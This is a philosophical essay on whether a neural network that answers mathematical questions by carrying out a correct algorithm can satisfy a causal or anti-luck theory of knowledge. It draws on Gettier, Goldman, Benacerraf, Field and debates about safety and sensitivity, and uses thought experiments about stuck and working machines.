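# Can Running a Correct Algorithm Replace a Causal Link to the Facts? Causal Theories of Knowledge and Neural Networks That Answer Mathematical Questions

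## Why a causal theory of knowledge has trouble with arithmetic

On a causal theory of knowledge, a person knows a fact only if that fact is causally connected to their belief in it. Someone who sees a vase on a table knows it is there partly because the vase caused the belief, through light reaching their eyes. Philosophers adopted such theories in the 1960s to rule out beliefs that are true by luck, and the theories do this fairly well for physical things such as vases and volcanoes. Arithmetic is harder to account for because 2 + 3 = 5 is a necessary truth, one that could not have been false, and on the usual understanding it does not cause anything. If knowledge requires a causal link to the fact known, then either the theory does not cover mathematics or nobody knows that 2 + 3 = 5.

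The difficulty has taken a new form now that neural networks answer mathematical questions, because researchers can inspect and alter the internal steps that lead to a network's answer. This suggests replacing the missing causal link with an implementation condition, which requires the network to produce its answer by carrying out an algorithm that is correct for that kind of question. Whether this condition can replace the causal link depends on why the link was required in the first place, which goes back to Edmund Gettier's example about a Ford.

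### Gettier's problem and Goldman's answer

Philosophers long analysed knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good enough reason to believe it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions are not sufficient. The argument assumes only that people can have good reason to believe something false, and that good reason for a belief carries over to whatever they correctly deduce from it.

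Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) gives a shortened version of the better-known of the two counterexamples. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford: Jones has owned one for years and has just offered Smith a ride in one. Smith also has a friend, Brown, and doesn't know where Brown is. Smith picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones owns no Ford and was driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. So Smith's belief is true and Smith has good reason for it, but it is not knowledge. Philosophers call any case in which a justified belief is true by luck a Gettier case.

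Goldman argued that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true, Brown's being in Barcelona, has nothing to do with his holding it. Smith might well have known if he had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, or if Jones had owned the Ford and the ride had resulted from Jones's owning it. On Goldman's account, knowledge therefore requires a causal connection between the fact that makes a belief true and the holding of the belief, a requirement called here the truth-maker condition.

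The condition covers knowledge by inference as well as by sight. A traveller who finds solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain once erupted knows this if the eruption left the lava. Now suppose that somebody carted all the lava away after the eruption, and that a century later somebody else, who knew nothing of the volcano, laid down fresh lava as a hoax. The traveller has the same evidence and draws the same true conclusion, but does not know it, because the eruption did not lead to the belief. A causal chain is not enough on its own, either. Goldman imagines a reporter who sees something happen and files a correct story, which the newspaper misprints as a denial. A reader who overlooks the word "not" ends up with a true belief, and an unbroken chain runs from the event to that belief. The reader still does not know, because the reader is mistaken about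 one link in the chain, which is what the newspaper printed. To know something by inference, a person must reconstruct the important links correctly, using inferences that the evidence supports.

The fact does not have to cause the belief either. If it did, nobody could know anything about the future. Suppose a friend says on Sunday that she intends to go downtown on Monday, and on Monday she goes. Her trip cannot have caused anyone's belief on Sunday that she would go, but her intention caused both the belief and the trip. Goldman calls cases with a common cause like this Pattern 2, and cases in which the fact helps cause the belief Pattern 1. If she instead changes her mind and kidnappers then force her downtown at gunpoint, the Sunday belief is true but was never knowledge, because her intention did not cause the trip.

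In Goldman's finished analysis, a person knows that p if and only if the fact that p has an "appropriate" causal connection with the person's believing it. Perception, memory and correctly reconstructed chains of either pattern count as appropriate, and Goldman deliberately left the list open. The knower does not have to produce a justification. Most people who know that Lincoln was born in 1809, for example, have forgotten where they read it. This will matter for machines, because an answer can count as knowledge without an accompanying defence.

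Goldman's 1967 theory covers only empirical knowledge. He limits it in the paper's opening paragraph because he thinks the traditional analysis is adequate for truths that are not empirical. The objection from mathematics therefore does not apply to his theory, only to theories that extend the causal condition to all knowledge.

The exemption looks too generous, because Gettier cases also arise in arithmetic. Suppose a normally reliable teacher mistakenly tells a pupil that 221, which is 13 times 17, is prime. As an exercise, the pupil, who has never considered whether 223 is prime, deduces that either 221 or 223 is prime. This is true because 223 is prime. The pupil's belief is justified and necessarily true, but the pupil is right only by luck, just as Smith was. Morton gives a more elaborate example in *learning by doing*, a draft on mathematical knowledge, in which an amateur finds a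 sound proof of an open problem in number theory but would have been just as satisfied with any of several fallacious variants. If justified true belief is not enough for knowledge in mathematics either, some further condition is needed, but the obvious candidate, a causal link to the fact, seems unavailable in mathematics.

### Benacerraf's argument

The classic statement of the trouble is by Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*. It begins with a pair of sentences: "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) They look alike, and the simplest theory of truth treats them alike. One is true because certain cities stand in a certain relation to New York, the other because certain numbers stand in a certain relation to 17. With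 a causal condition on knowledge added, the argument runs:

1. A sentence about numbers is true, when it is true, because there are objects, the numbers, that have the properties and relations the sentence attributes to them.
2. To know that a sentence is true, a person must stand in some causal relation to the things the sentence is about.
3. Numbers, as people ordinarily conceive of them, stand in no causal relations to anything.
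4. Therefore nobody knows any sentence about numbers to be true.

Benacerraf's causal condition differs slightly from Goldman's. Goldman required a causal link to the fact, whereas Benacerraf requires one to the objects the fact involves. In his example, Hermione knows that the black thing in her hand is a truffle, and its being a truffle is part of the causal explanation of her belief. The two conditions are nearly equivalent for truffles, but arithmetical beliefs meet neither. Pattern 2 does not help, because it would require a common cause of both the belief and the fact that 2 + 3 = 5, and nothing caused that fact.

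Chateaubriand (2005) lays out the argument in nearly these steps in *Platonism in Mathematics*, which grew out of a reply to Benacerraf at the original symposium, and finds it unpersuasive as a refutation. Anyone who thinks that mathematical knowledge is knowledge already has a counterexample to the causal condition, so insisting on the condition begs the question. That seems right, but Benacerraf's own claim is more cautious. He presupposes that people have mathematical knowledge and concludes that no available theory explains both how mathematical sentences are true and how anyone finds out that they are.

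Benacerraf argues that appealing to proof does not solve the problem by itself. People can check proofs, which are marks on paper or sounds and so can have causal effects. If a mathematical sentence were true simply because it followed from certain axioms by certain rules, checking a proof would explain how someone knows it. But the account must also explain why being derivable amounts to being true, in the same sense that it is true that some cities are older than New York. Without that explanation, a proof connects a person with a derivation, but the derivation's connection to the numbers remains unexplained.

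Most philosophers who resist the argument give up its second step. David Lewis accepted causal accounts of knowledge "in their place" but thought that mathematics refutes them as general theories, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* reports. For Lewis, the causal link ensures that beliefs would have been different had the facts been different. Necessary facts could not have been different, so knowledge of them does not require such a link. But the pupil with the two primes arrived at a necessary truth by luck, so a theory of knowledge still needs some condition that excludes the pupil's belief.

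### Two ways to keep the causal condition

Goldman's paper already contained one way to keep the causal condition, though he did not intend it for mathematics. People know general facts, such as that all men are mortal, but it is odd to suppose that a general fact affects anyone directly. People encounter instances, such as the deaths of George, John and Oscar. Goldman therefore added the rule that if x is logically related to y, and y is a cause of z, then x is a cause of z. George's death caused a belief about George, and the general fact is logically related to George's mortality, so the general fact counts as a cause of the belief that all men are mortal.

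The rule is far too permissive when applied to necessary truths. In standard logic, a necessary truth follows from any statement, because no statement can be true while a necessary truth is false. So 2 + 3 = 5 is logically related to Jones's owning a Ford, to the lava, and to last night's rain. Each of those caused something, and by the rule 2 + 3 = 5 caused it too. Every truth of arithmetic therefore becomes a cause of every belief anyone holds, and any true mathematical belief, even a wild guess, automatically meets the truth-maker condition.

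The failure does not depend on that reading of "logically related". *Meeting 11* (2021), a handout for a philosophy seminar on explanatory relations, notes that Goldman's examples sometimes need x to entail y and sometimes need y to entail x, and gives a counterexample to each version. Suppose somebody drops a piece of chalk and it breaks. The compound fact that the chalk fell and that there are infinitely many primes entails that the chalk fell, so on one reading the compound fact caused the break. On the other reading, the existence of the set whose only member is the chalk caused the break.

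Goldman could reply that a guesser would still fail the requirement of a correct reconstruction by warranted inferences. He may be right, but then only the reconstruction distinguishes knowers from guessers, since every true mathematical belief has the causal connection automatically. Restricting the rule to general facts and their instances doesn't help either, because the instances of a law of arithmetic are also facts of arithmetic, and are as causally inert as the law.

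*Meeting 11* also offers a repair. It replaces logical relation with grounding, the non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died. Grounding is much more selective than entailment. The fact that somebody in the room owns a dog is grounded in Ellie's being in the room and owning one, not in last night's rain. The repair improves the theory for general and compound facts about the world, and it lifts the restriction to empirical knowledge. For pure arithmetic, however, it shifts the problem to how the chain of grounds connects to the mind. Unless sums hold in virtue of things people can perceive, that connection has to be something like intuition, which the repaired theory permits in one version but does not explain.

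The other way out is to deny that numbers are inert. Benjamin Callard argued in 2007 that abstract objects could act on brains, mostly by answering objections. He held that a cause need not touch what it affects, since action at a distance is at least intelligible. Nor must a cause change in return, since Newton's third law, which requires this, is only an empirical truth and might have been false. Without such assumptions, he thought, there is no contradiction in an unchanging number imparting energy to a brain. Montero (2022), in *Mathematical platonism and the causal relevance of abstracta*, also tries to make room for abstract objects to play a causal role.

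Park (2018), in *Can Mathematical Objects Be Causally Efficacious?*, gives a reply that seems decisive here. People actually have mathematical knowledge, and a mere possibility cannot explain something actual, just as the possibility of gravity would not explain why an apple fell. To explain how anyone knows that 2 + 3 = 5, numbers would have to actually act on brains. But numbers have no location in space or time, so a neuroscientist would have no place or time in which to look for their influence. Park also asks why numbers should affect brains but not rocks. A further problem, which neither of them raises in this form, is that people get sums wrong. If the number 5 acts on everyone who adds 2 and 3, something else has to explain why some of them say 6. The natural explanation is that they made a mistake in the calculation, but then it looks as if the calculation would also explain why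 others get the sum right.

McGinn's *An Audacious Solution to the Mind-Math Problem* makes a bolder proposal. It counts entailment as a causal relation, so that mathematical reality causes mathematical belief in an extended sense. Entailment is an awkward choice because a necessary truth on its own entails only other necessary truths, and it is never necessary that a given person believes anything. Morton takes a milder position and regards claims like Callard's as drastic and unnecessary. He holds that a person can believe that the square root of 144 is 12 because it is, in the sense that any good explanation of the belief will rely on the fact. This report will return to whether a fact's presence in the explanation amounts to a link with the fact, since on some views mathematics is part of the explanation of every belief.

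### Field's version

The causal theory of knowledge lost most of its supporters for reasons that had little to do with numbers. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, says that the theory does not seem to fit knowledge of general truths or of events far away in space and time. Its inventor had given it up by 1976, and according to *Meeting 11* it now has virtually no defenders among epistemologists. If the trouble with arithmetic depended on the theory, it would have stopped being a problem when most epistemologists abandoned the theory.

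The problem survived because Hartry Field restated it in 1989 without relying on any theory of knowledge. Field observes that, for the great majority of mathematical sentences, if most mathematicians accept the sentence, then it is true. Nobody thinks this is a coincidence, so people who believe in mathematical objects need to explain it. They can explain part of it easily, because mathematicians accept most sentences on the basis of proofs from axioms. But they must still explain why the axioms that mathematicians accept tend to be true. Field allows that trial and error might explain why the axioms are consistent with one another, since mathematicians revise them when contradictions appear, but consistency does not in general guarantee truth. Field holds that if an explanation appears impossible in principle, that undermines the beliefs, whatever other reasons there may be for holding them.

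Clarke-Doane stresses that Field grants at the outset that the mathematical beliefs are true, so he is not making the sceptic's demand to prove everything from nothing. Field's challenge also does not require that anyone already have an explanation of why those beliefs are reliable. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before there was a science of vision, though a reason to think such a science impossible would have undermined that trust. Clarke-Doane doubts, however, that "explain the reliability" has any clear sense in which the explanation is impossible and lacking it would undermine the beliefs. If it means showing that mathematicians could not easily have ended up with false beliefs, for instance, then evolution might supply the explanation, at least for elementary arithmetic.

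Some critics think Field assumes that the explanation must be causal, and so implicitly reintroduces Benacerraf's condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Øystein Linnebo's counterexample to this assumption. A theory stated in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is consistent exactly when there is a structure in which all its statements are true. A theorem explains this perfect correlation, though neither side causally influences the other.

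The example is encouraging for the implementation condition, because a pocket calculator's accuracy can be explained in the same mixed way. The causal part of the explanation is that the circuits carry out a certain procedure, and the mathematical part is that this procedure yields the sum for every pair of numbers the machine can hold. Together they explain why the calculator's answers match the sums, without any causal link between the circuits and the number 5. They don't explain how anyone knows the mathematical part, so Field's question about axioms arises again there. But the calculator's own reliability is no mystery, since an engineer designed it to add, which is not true of a neural network.

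### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, which may be a sum, a photograph or a sentence, goes in as a list of numbers, and layers of simple units transform the list step by step. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own factors, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The numbers that the units produce are called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations depend on the input, and those of the last layer encode the answer.

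The weights come from training. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this cycle, often millions of times. A language model is a large network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. It answers "2 + 3 =" by predicting what comes next, without a programmer ever having written down a method for adding.

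A simple example shows why this matters. A network with a single unit and two inputs, a and b, outputs w₁a + w₂b, so it adds when both weights equal 1. If every training example happens to be a doubling, such as 1 + 1, 4 + 4 or 7 + 7, any two weights that sum to 2 will give perfect answers. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 turn 7 + 7 into 10.5 + 3.5, which is 14, but they turn 2 + 3 into 4.5. The network's correct answers did not come from addition, and testing it on more doublings would never have revealed the fault, but anyone who inspected the weights would see it immediately. A network with billions of weights can't be checked this easily, but researchers can still record any activation, overwrite it during the calculation and see how the answer changes.

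A network that classifies photographs can satisfy the truth-maker condition. Cats reflected light into cameras, people labelled the pictures, and the labels shaped the weights; the cat in a new photograph then helps to cause the answer "cat". Answers to sums also have a causal history, but it leads back only to the people or programs that worked out the training examples, with no further causal step to the fact that 2 + 3 = 5. The view that numbers are causally active is harder to defend for networks than for brains, because the weights and the input already settle each step of the calculation and leave the numbers no causal role.

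Whether a network believes anything is a separate and unsettled question, but we can assume for the sake of argument that its answer can stand in for a belief. The answer is true or false, and something inside the machine produced it, so we can ask whether it was right by luck.

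## A machine that is stuck on the answer "valid"

In this thought experiment, a machine labels each sentence in a list "valid" or "invalid". A sentence is logically valid if its form alone guarantees its truth, as with "Either it is raining or it is not raining." Independent checks have confirmed every label except the last five, which are all "valid". We have no opinions of our own about which sentences are valid, so we accept these five labels because the machine has been right so far. Then somebody we trust tells us that the machine was stuck for the last five sentences and would have printed "valid" for any sentence.

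Clarke-Doane uses this example to test a principle about evidence, but it works just as well for testing conditions on knowledge. Suppose the five sentences are valid. Then our five beliefs are necessarily true, because a sentence's validity, like the sum of two numbers, could not have been different. The beliefs were also justified before the bad news, because the machine's record was good. But they were true by luck, so this is a Gettier case about necessary truths. Any condition that replaces the causal link should exclude these beliefs without excluding what people learn from a working machine. The truth-maker condition cannot distinguish the stuck machine from the working one, because a sentence's validity has no effect on either.

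It helps to be definite about the working machine. Let every sentence on the list consist of simple sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not". The working machine goes through all the ways in which the simple sentences could be true or false, and prints "valid" if the whole sentence comes out true every time. Three simple sentences give eight combinations to check. (No machine could do as much for the richer logic of "all" and "some", because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm sorts all of its sentences correctly.)

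### Sensitivity, and safety for a single answer

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people know something by a given method only if they would not have believed it by that method had it been false (*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A belief that meets this requirement is called sensitive. The requirement handles stopped clocks well. In *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn (2011) describe Sam, who glances at Big Ben at three o'clock and believes it is three, unaware that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He would have believed the same thing had he walked past at five to three, so his belief is insensitive and he does not know the time.

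The stuck machine resembles a stopped clock, but its answers pass the sensitivity test. On David Lewis's standard account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible situations where A holds that are most like the actual one. A valid sentence is invalid in no possible situation, so there are no situations to check, and the conditional counts as true by default. Every belief in a necessary truth is therefore sensitive, including a guess. Lewis accepted this consequence. In a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, he says that believing a necessary truth is an infallible way of being right, "no matter how it came to be believed."

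Requiring beliefs to be safe does not solve the problem, although safety does concern how easily a person could have gone wrong. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) defines a belief as safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on the same question by the same method. A belief is unsafe if the fact could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or if the belief could easily have been different while the fact stayed the same. A sentence's validity could not have been different, and a machine that is stuck on "valid" could not easily have printed "invalid", so all five beliefs are safe. The more firmly the machine is stuck, the safer they are, and a working machine with a loose wire would produce less safe beliefs.

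A machine that is stuck on one answer poses a different problem for safety than one that answers at random. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, imagines Paige, who enters 12 × 13 into a calculator that answers at random and happens to get 156. If safety requires only that the proposition she believes be true wherever she believes it, her belief is trivially safe. If safety requires that she could not easily have answered the question wrongly, her belief is unsafe, because the screen could easily have read 146. The second requirement deals with random answers, but it makes no difference for a machine that can give only one answer.

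### Safety over similar questions

Timothy Williamson's remedy is to consider neighbouring questions as well. In an example from Clarke-Doane and Baras, someone works out a restaurant tip with an unreliable rule of thumb that happens to give the right figure for 20% of $9.98, $2.00 to the nearest cent. The rule could not easily have given a wrong answer for that bill, but the person could easily have used it on another bill and got that one wrong, so the belief does not count as safe. The same reasoning applies to a computer that tests for prime numbers and gets stuck on "prime" for ten numbers, all of which happen to be prime. Its user could easily have entered a composite number and formed a false belief.

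Clarke-Doane had explained the problem with the stuck machine in the same way. The machine could easily have reached an invalid sentence, and it would still have printed "valid". Learning that it was stuck is therefore evidence that we could easily have had false beliefs about validity, even though we could not easily have been wrong about any of those five sentences. A working machine would have printed "invalid" for an invalid sentence, so safety over similar questions correctly distinguishes the two machines.

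Clarke-Doane wants this result to defend a principle he calls Modal Security. Evidence can count against a belief by indicating that it is false, or it can undermine the belief by removing its support without indicating that it is false. Learning that one has taken a pill that produces random opinions is undermining evidence. According to Modal Security, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. If this is right, Field's challenge may have no force against mathematical beliefs that people were bound to form, since neither the beliefs nor their truth could have been different. The stuck machine looked like a counterexample because it involved safe and sensitive beliefs that evidence still undermines, but widening the definition of safety removes the counterexample.

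The diagnosis assumes that the machine could easily have reached an invalid sentence. Suppose instead that the list came from a source that, for reasons unconnected with logic, was always going to contain only valid sentences. The stuck machine would then meet even the widened condition. Clarke-Doane considers this case and doubts that the news would still undermine our beliefs if we knew that invalid sentences were only a remote possibility. He seems to be right, because anyone who knows that the list contains only valid sentences has a reason independent of the machine to believe the labels.

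But someone can lack that knowledge and still have beliefs that are in fact safe. The labels would then be as informative as a "valid" sticker on the front of the machine, and it is hard to accept that anyone could learn logic from a sticker. The small network in the previous section, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, would be in the same position if the only sums anyone could easily have asked it for were doublings. Its answers to all those questions would be safe, but it still would not be adding.

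Clarke-Doane and Baras resist a more extreme case like this, which they adapt from David Faraci. Aya gets prime numbers from a computer and then learns that it has been generating numbers at random, though it would have given her the same primes in every possible situation. They reply that nobody can simply stipulate such necessities, and that a generator which could produce only primes would not be random. This is a good reply to Aya's case, but it does not help with the restricted list, because a jammed printer and a list that was always going to be short and dull are both coherent possibilities.

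### Which questions count as similar

Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful account of when two questions are similar enough, and they report that Williamson apparently thinks no informative account is possible. Duncan Pritchard has tried to do without such an account. He first limited his theory to contingent truths, those that could have been false, but the difficulty remained. Hirvelä borrows an example from John Greco in which Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Every frog that could easily have been there is also green, so his belief is safe even though he cannot tell green from red. Pritchard later required that the basis on which a person forms a belief should not easily lead to a false belief about any subject.

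Whether someone knows then depends on what their basis includes. Hirvelä describes Tom, who takes a thermometer at random from a box in which, unknown to him, only one works. He happens to pick the working one and correctly reads his temperature as 38.2 °C. If his basis is this particular thermometer in working order, he counts as knowing his temperature, because he could not easily have gone wrong. If his basis is the use of some thermometer from the box, he does not count as knowing it, because he could easily have gone wrong. But too broad a basis can rule out clear cases of knowledge. Someone who sees a rock while driving through a district full of fake barns surely knows that it is a rock, even though the same eyesight could easily have led them to mistake a fake for a barn.

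Hirvelä's own proposal limits the relevant beliefs to possible answers to the question the person is trying to settle, reached by the same intellectually virtuous method. Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, had already suggested that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Both proposals deny that Paige knows the product of 12 × 13, because her calculator could easily have given a wrong one. The stuck machine is harder for them because, if the question is "Is this sentence valid?", the only answer it could give is the true one. The proposals exclude the machine only if the question is broader, such as which sentences are valid. Hirvelä offers only rough guidelines for identifying the question, based on what the person wants to find out and on the context, and a person may well want to find out about a single sentence.

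Bernecker (*Against global method safety*, 2020) objects to the whole strategy because some methods can yield only one belief, which leaves no similar beliefs to examine. He concludes that the widened condition is too restrictive. Such methods also give a reason to think the condition is sometimes too weak, since the stuck machine is very nearly one of them.

Roland and Cogburn raise a different difficulty by altering the example of a calculator that always answers "prime". In their version, Sam's calculator is broken, but a benevolent demon makes sure that it displays only correct answers. Sam asks whether 131,071 is prime and comes to believe, correctly, that it is. He would have got the right answer about any other number too, so his belief is safe no matter how wide a range of similar questions we consider. Roland and Cogburn think he still does not know that the number is prime.

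For cases like this, Pritchard adds the condition that the true belief should result from the person's own cognitive abilities. He developed it for a man whose broken thermometer gives random readings while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match them. The temperature there follows the man's beliefs, when his beliefs should follow the temperature. But no helper can make a number prime, so the demon has to fit the display to the facts, which is the right direction. Sam also does exactly what he would do with a working calculator, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by appealing to his abilities. In *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024), Roland and Cogburn argue that Pritchard's more recent version, which is about risk instead of luck, does not solve the problem either.

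The example leaves out how the demon finds the answers. If the demon tests each number by trial division, the demon and the calculator together form a working calculator with an unusual processor, and it is much less obvious that Sam fails to know. If the demon always happens to guess correctly, it is much clearer that Sam doesn't know. Safety is the same in both versions if we hold the demon's success fixed, and the difference lies in how the answer was produced.

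### Reliability and the choice of a process

After giving up the causal theory, Goldman developed process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. The theory doesn't require a causal link to the fact, so it can easily cover arithmetic. It also seems to give the right result for both machines. The machine that checks all the combinations always gives the right label, while the one that always prints "valid" is right only as often as the sentences it is given are valid.

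Reliabilists face a problem because every belief results from a process that fits many descriptions. Suppose the machine labelled 995 sentences correctly before it got stuck and five more afterwards. We could describe the process as consulting this machine, which has been right 1,000 times out of 1,000. We could also describe it as consulting the machine while it is stuck, which might be right half the time over a long and varied list, or as consulting the stuck machine about those five sentences, which is right every time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists can solve it only with a rule that selects one description in each case.

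Safety has the same weakness, because it also refers to a method. Clarke-Doane concedes that if "the last belief formed by the machine" counted as a kind of belief, Modal Security might fail from the start. He and Baras add that arguably every serious theory of knowledge faces some version of the problem. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem.

Hirvelä thinks a partial solution is enough. Only virtuous methods can lead to knowledge, so a theory needs to say only when two virtuous methods are the same. He says they must be equally reliable over the same range of propositions, use the same faculty, such as sight or memory, and suit the same circumstances. Relying on calculators is one such method for Paige, and the fault in her calculator does not change which method she is using. This works for people who consult machines, but it ignores the process inside the machine. That process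 is the relevant one when the question is whether the machine's own answer is right by luck, and it can't be described in terms of sight or memory.

It is more natural to describe the two machines by their algorithms. One checks every combination of truth and falsehood, and the other prints "valid" whatever the input. These descriptions give the steps that led to the label and imply what would happen with other sentences, without mentioning which sentences happened to come up. Some choice remains, because a system may carry out more than one algorithm under different descriptions, but evidence from inside the machine can rule some descriptions out.

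### Believing something because it is true

It may seem simpler to say that the stuck machine is at fault because it printed "valid" for some reason other than the sentences' validity. *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* (Bogardus and Perrin 2020) builds a theory called explanationism on this idea. According to the theory, a person knows something when its truth plays a crucial role in explaining why the person believes it.

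Bogardus and Perrin support the theory with an example in which someone seems to have knowledge although her belief is not safe. Smith reads 8:22 from an extremely accurate atomic clock at exactly 8:22. Someone has left a radioactive isotope near the clock, and at any moment it could decay and freeze the display at "8:22", but it has not yet done so. Smith could easily have looked a minute earlier or later at a frozen clock, so her belief is neither safe nor sensitive, but they find it obvious that she knows the time. If they are right, her knowledge depends on how the clock was working when she looked at it, not on how it might have failed. Not everyone shares such intuitions. On Hirvelä's theory, a person who correctly believes that a glass contains pure water does not know this if an acquaintance could easily have poisoned the water undetectably.

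Bogardus and Perrin adapt a test from the philosopher of science Michael Strevens to determine when a fact plays a crucial role. Strevens starts with an argument whose premises describe the influences on an event and whose conclusion is that the event occurs. He then makes the premises as abstract as possible while keeping the argument valid. Whatever remains in the premises made a difference to the event. The test gives the right result for the stuck machine, because the jam alone accounts for the label and the sentence's validity is removed from the premises.

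The premise about validity seems to drop out for the working machine too. The circuits and the input together determine what the machine prints, so an argument that describes them doesn't need that premise. Worse, if a valid argument is one whose premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, then any premise that is a necessary truth can be removed, because removing it opens up no new possibilities. Bogardus and Perrin keep removing premises until the *explanation* fails, instead of using Strevens's stopping point. This avoids the second problem but leaves the reader to judge when an explanation has failed.

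Davies (2025), in *Consequences of Explanationism*, finds a similar gap in their treatment of perception. The fact that there seems to be a computer in front of you may be enough to explain your belief that there is one, which leaves the computer itself out of the explanation. Davies points out that Strevens's own theory can fix this, because the computer makes a difference to how things look, which makes a difference to the belief, and so the computer makes a difference to the belief. The same fix fails for the working machine, at least if the explanation consists of physical causes. Each state of its circuits results from the one before, and tracing them back leads to the ink on the list, never to the sentence's validity. Davies also uses examples of knowledge by deduction to argue that knowledge does not require explanation by the fact, which is a serious objection to a theory meant to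 cover mathematics.

Clarke-Doane objects that "because" is either too easy to satisfy here or lacks a clear purpose. If it means only that the best explanation of the output implies the truth in question, a machine that printed logical truths themselves would always satisfy it, since every explanation implies every logical truth. One could instead use a more discriminating relation such as grounding, which *Meeting 11* recommends. But he then asks why people should give up a belief on learning that it is not grounded in its truth, if they have no reason to doubt that it is safe and sensitive.

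Clarke-Doane and Baras also suggest why the missing connection seems to matter. In ordinary life, a belief with no connection to the facts is usually unreliable. Someone who hallucinates a glass of water may be right that there is one nearby, but people who trust hallucinations are usually wrong. On their account, we therefore learn to distrust unconnected beliefs, and we carry the distrust over to cases where it has no basis. They would prefer a safe and sensitive belief with no connection to the facts over a connected belief that was neither safe nor sensitive.

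That preference is reasonable for someone who just wants true beliefs, but it does not settle whether the stuck machine with the restricted list provides knowledge. In that case the habit of distrust seems to have a real basis, since the list alone accounts for the correct labels. "Because" is a natural word for what the working machine has and the stuck one lacks, but it needs an analysis that relies on neither causation by abstract facts nor mere implication.

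### If 2 + 3 were 6

One might try to get that analysis from sensitivity after all, by allowing conditionals with impossible antecedents to be false. Suppose two adding machines both display 5 for 2 + 3, but one works and the other is stuck on 5. On this proposal, if 2 + 3 were 6, the working machine would display 6 and the stuck machine would still display 5. Such conditionals are not obviously nonsense. Field notes that mathematicians can say sensible things about what would follow if the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, were false. On Lewis's account, however, all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true. Anyone who wants some of them to be false therefore needs impossible situations as well as possible ones, and a way of deciding which of these situations are most like the actual one.

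The working adder shows how hard that decision is. If we hold its wiring and the laws of electricity fixed, the same currents flow and it displays 5, just like the stuck machine. If instead we hold fixed that the machine adds correctly, it displays 6, but then we have assumed what we wanted to test. Bogardus and Perrin describe Faraci's original version of the random generator and remark that if one of its numbers had, impossibly, not been prime, the computer would not have produced it. Yet nothing in that computer checks whether numbers are prime. Such judgements seem to depend on the assumptions people bring to them.

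Field considered the suggestion that the adder's output depends on the arithmetic because physics uses mathematics. If the mathematical facts were different, the same physical laws would have different consequences, and perhaps the adder would display 6. Clarke-Doane thinks this suggestion deserves more respect than Field gave it. But the laws that govern a jammed display use mathematics too, so it is no longer clear that the stuck machine would go on displaying 5. And if 2 + 3 is both 5 and 6, then 5 = 6, and subtracting 5 from each side gives 0 = 1. The supposition has no definite consequences for a machine until someone decides how much of the remaining arithmetic to keep.

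Requiring this stronger kind of sensitivity would also rule out much ordinary knowledge. Clarke-Doane's example is the principle that atoms arranged in the shape of a car make up a car. If true, the principle is presumably a necessary truth, and people would have believed it even if it had been false. Few people would conclude from this that nobody knows whether they are sitting in a car.

An easier way to distinguish the two adders is to change the question rather than the arithmetic. If someone had entered 2 + 4, the working machine would have displayed 6 and the stuck one 5. The antecedent of this conditional is possible, and the machine's construction determines whether the conditional is true. It remains true even if nobody could easily have entered 2 + 4, so it also applies to the machine with the restricted list.

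### The implementation condition

The proposed replacement for the causal link builds on this. An answer that a machine gives to a question meets the implementation condition if and only if there is an algorithm such that:

1. the algorithm gives the right answer to every question of that kind;
2. the machine carries out the algorithm on this question, and in its present state would carry it out on other questions of the kind;
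3. the machine's answer is the result of carrying it out.

To carry out an algorithm is, roughly, to have internal states that correspond to its steps and depend on one another as the steps do. The next section gives an exact definition.

The first clause requires the kind of question to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the stuck machine would qualify, because printing "valid" every time is a correct algorithm for valid sentences. Here the kind is whether a sentence is valid, for any sentence built from a certain number of simple ones, including sentences that nobody was likely to put on the list. For an adding network, it is the sum of any two numbers that the network can take as input. The generality problem returns here in a smaller form, because the wording of the question usually indicates the kind, but somebody still has to set its limits. For example, a network that adds correctly up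 to 99 may fail at 100.

The third clause excludes a machine whose working parts play no role in its answer. The stuck machine's circuits may have kept checking every combination correctly while only its printer jammed. The machine would then have run a correct algorithm and printed a correct label, but the algorithm would not have produced the label. Someone who looked only at the circuits and the output could not tell.

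The condition is mainly meant to secure safety over similar questions. A machine that would carry out a correct algorithm on every question of the kind would get the similar questions right, provided it could not easily have broken down. The condition does not require that breakdowns be unlikely. If the machine checked all the combinations correctly just before a jam that could easily have come sooner, its answer meets the condition without being safe, just as Smith's clock gave the right time in the normal way. The condition also specifies the process as the algorithm, a description that reliabilism lacks. Sensitivity remains trivial, and the condition is not meant to change that.

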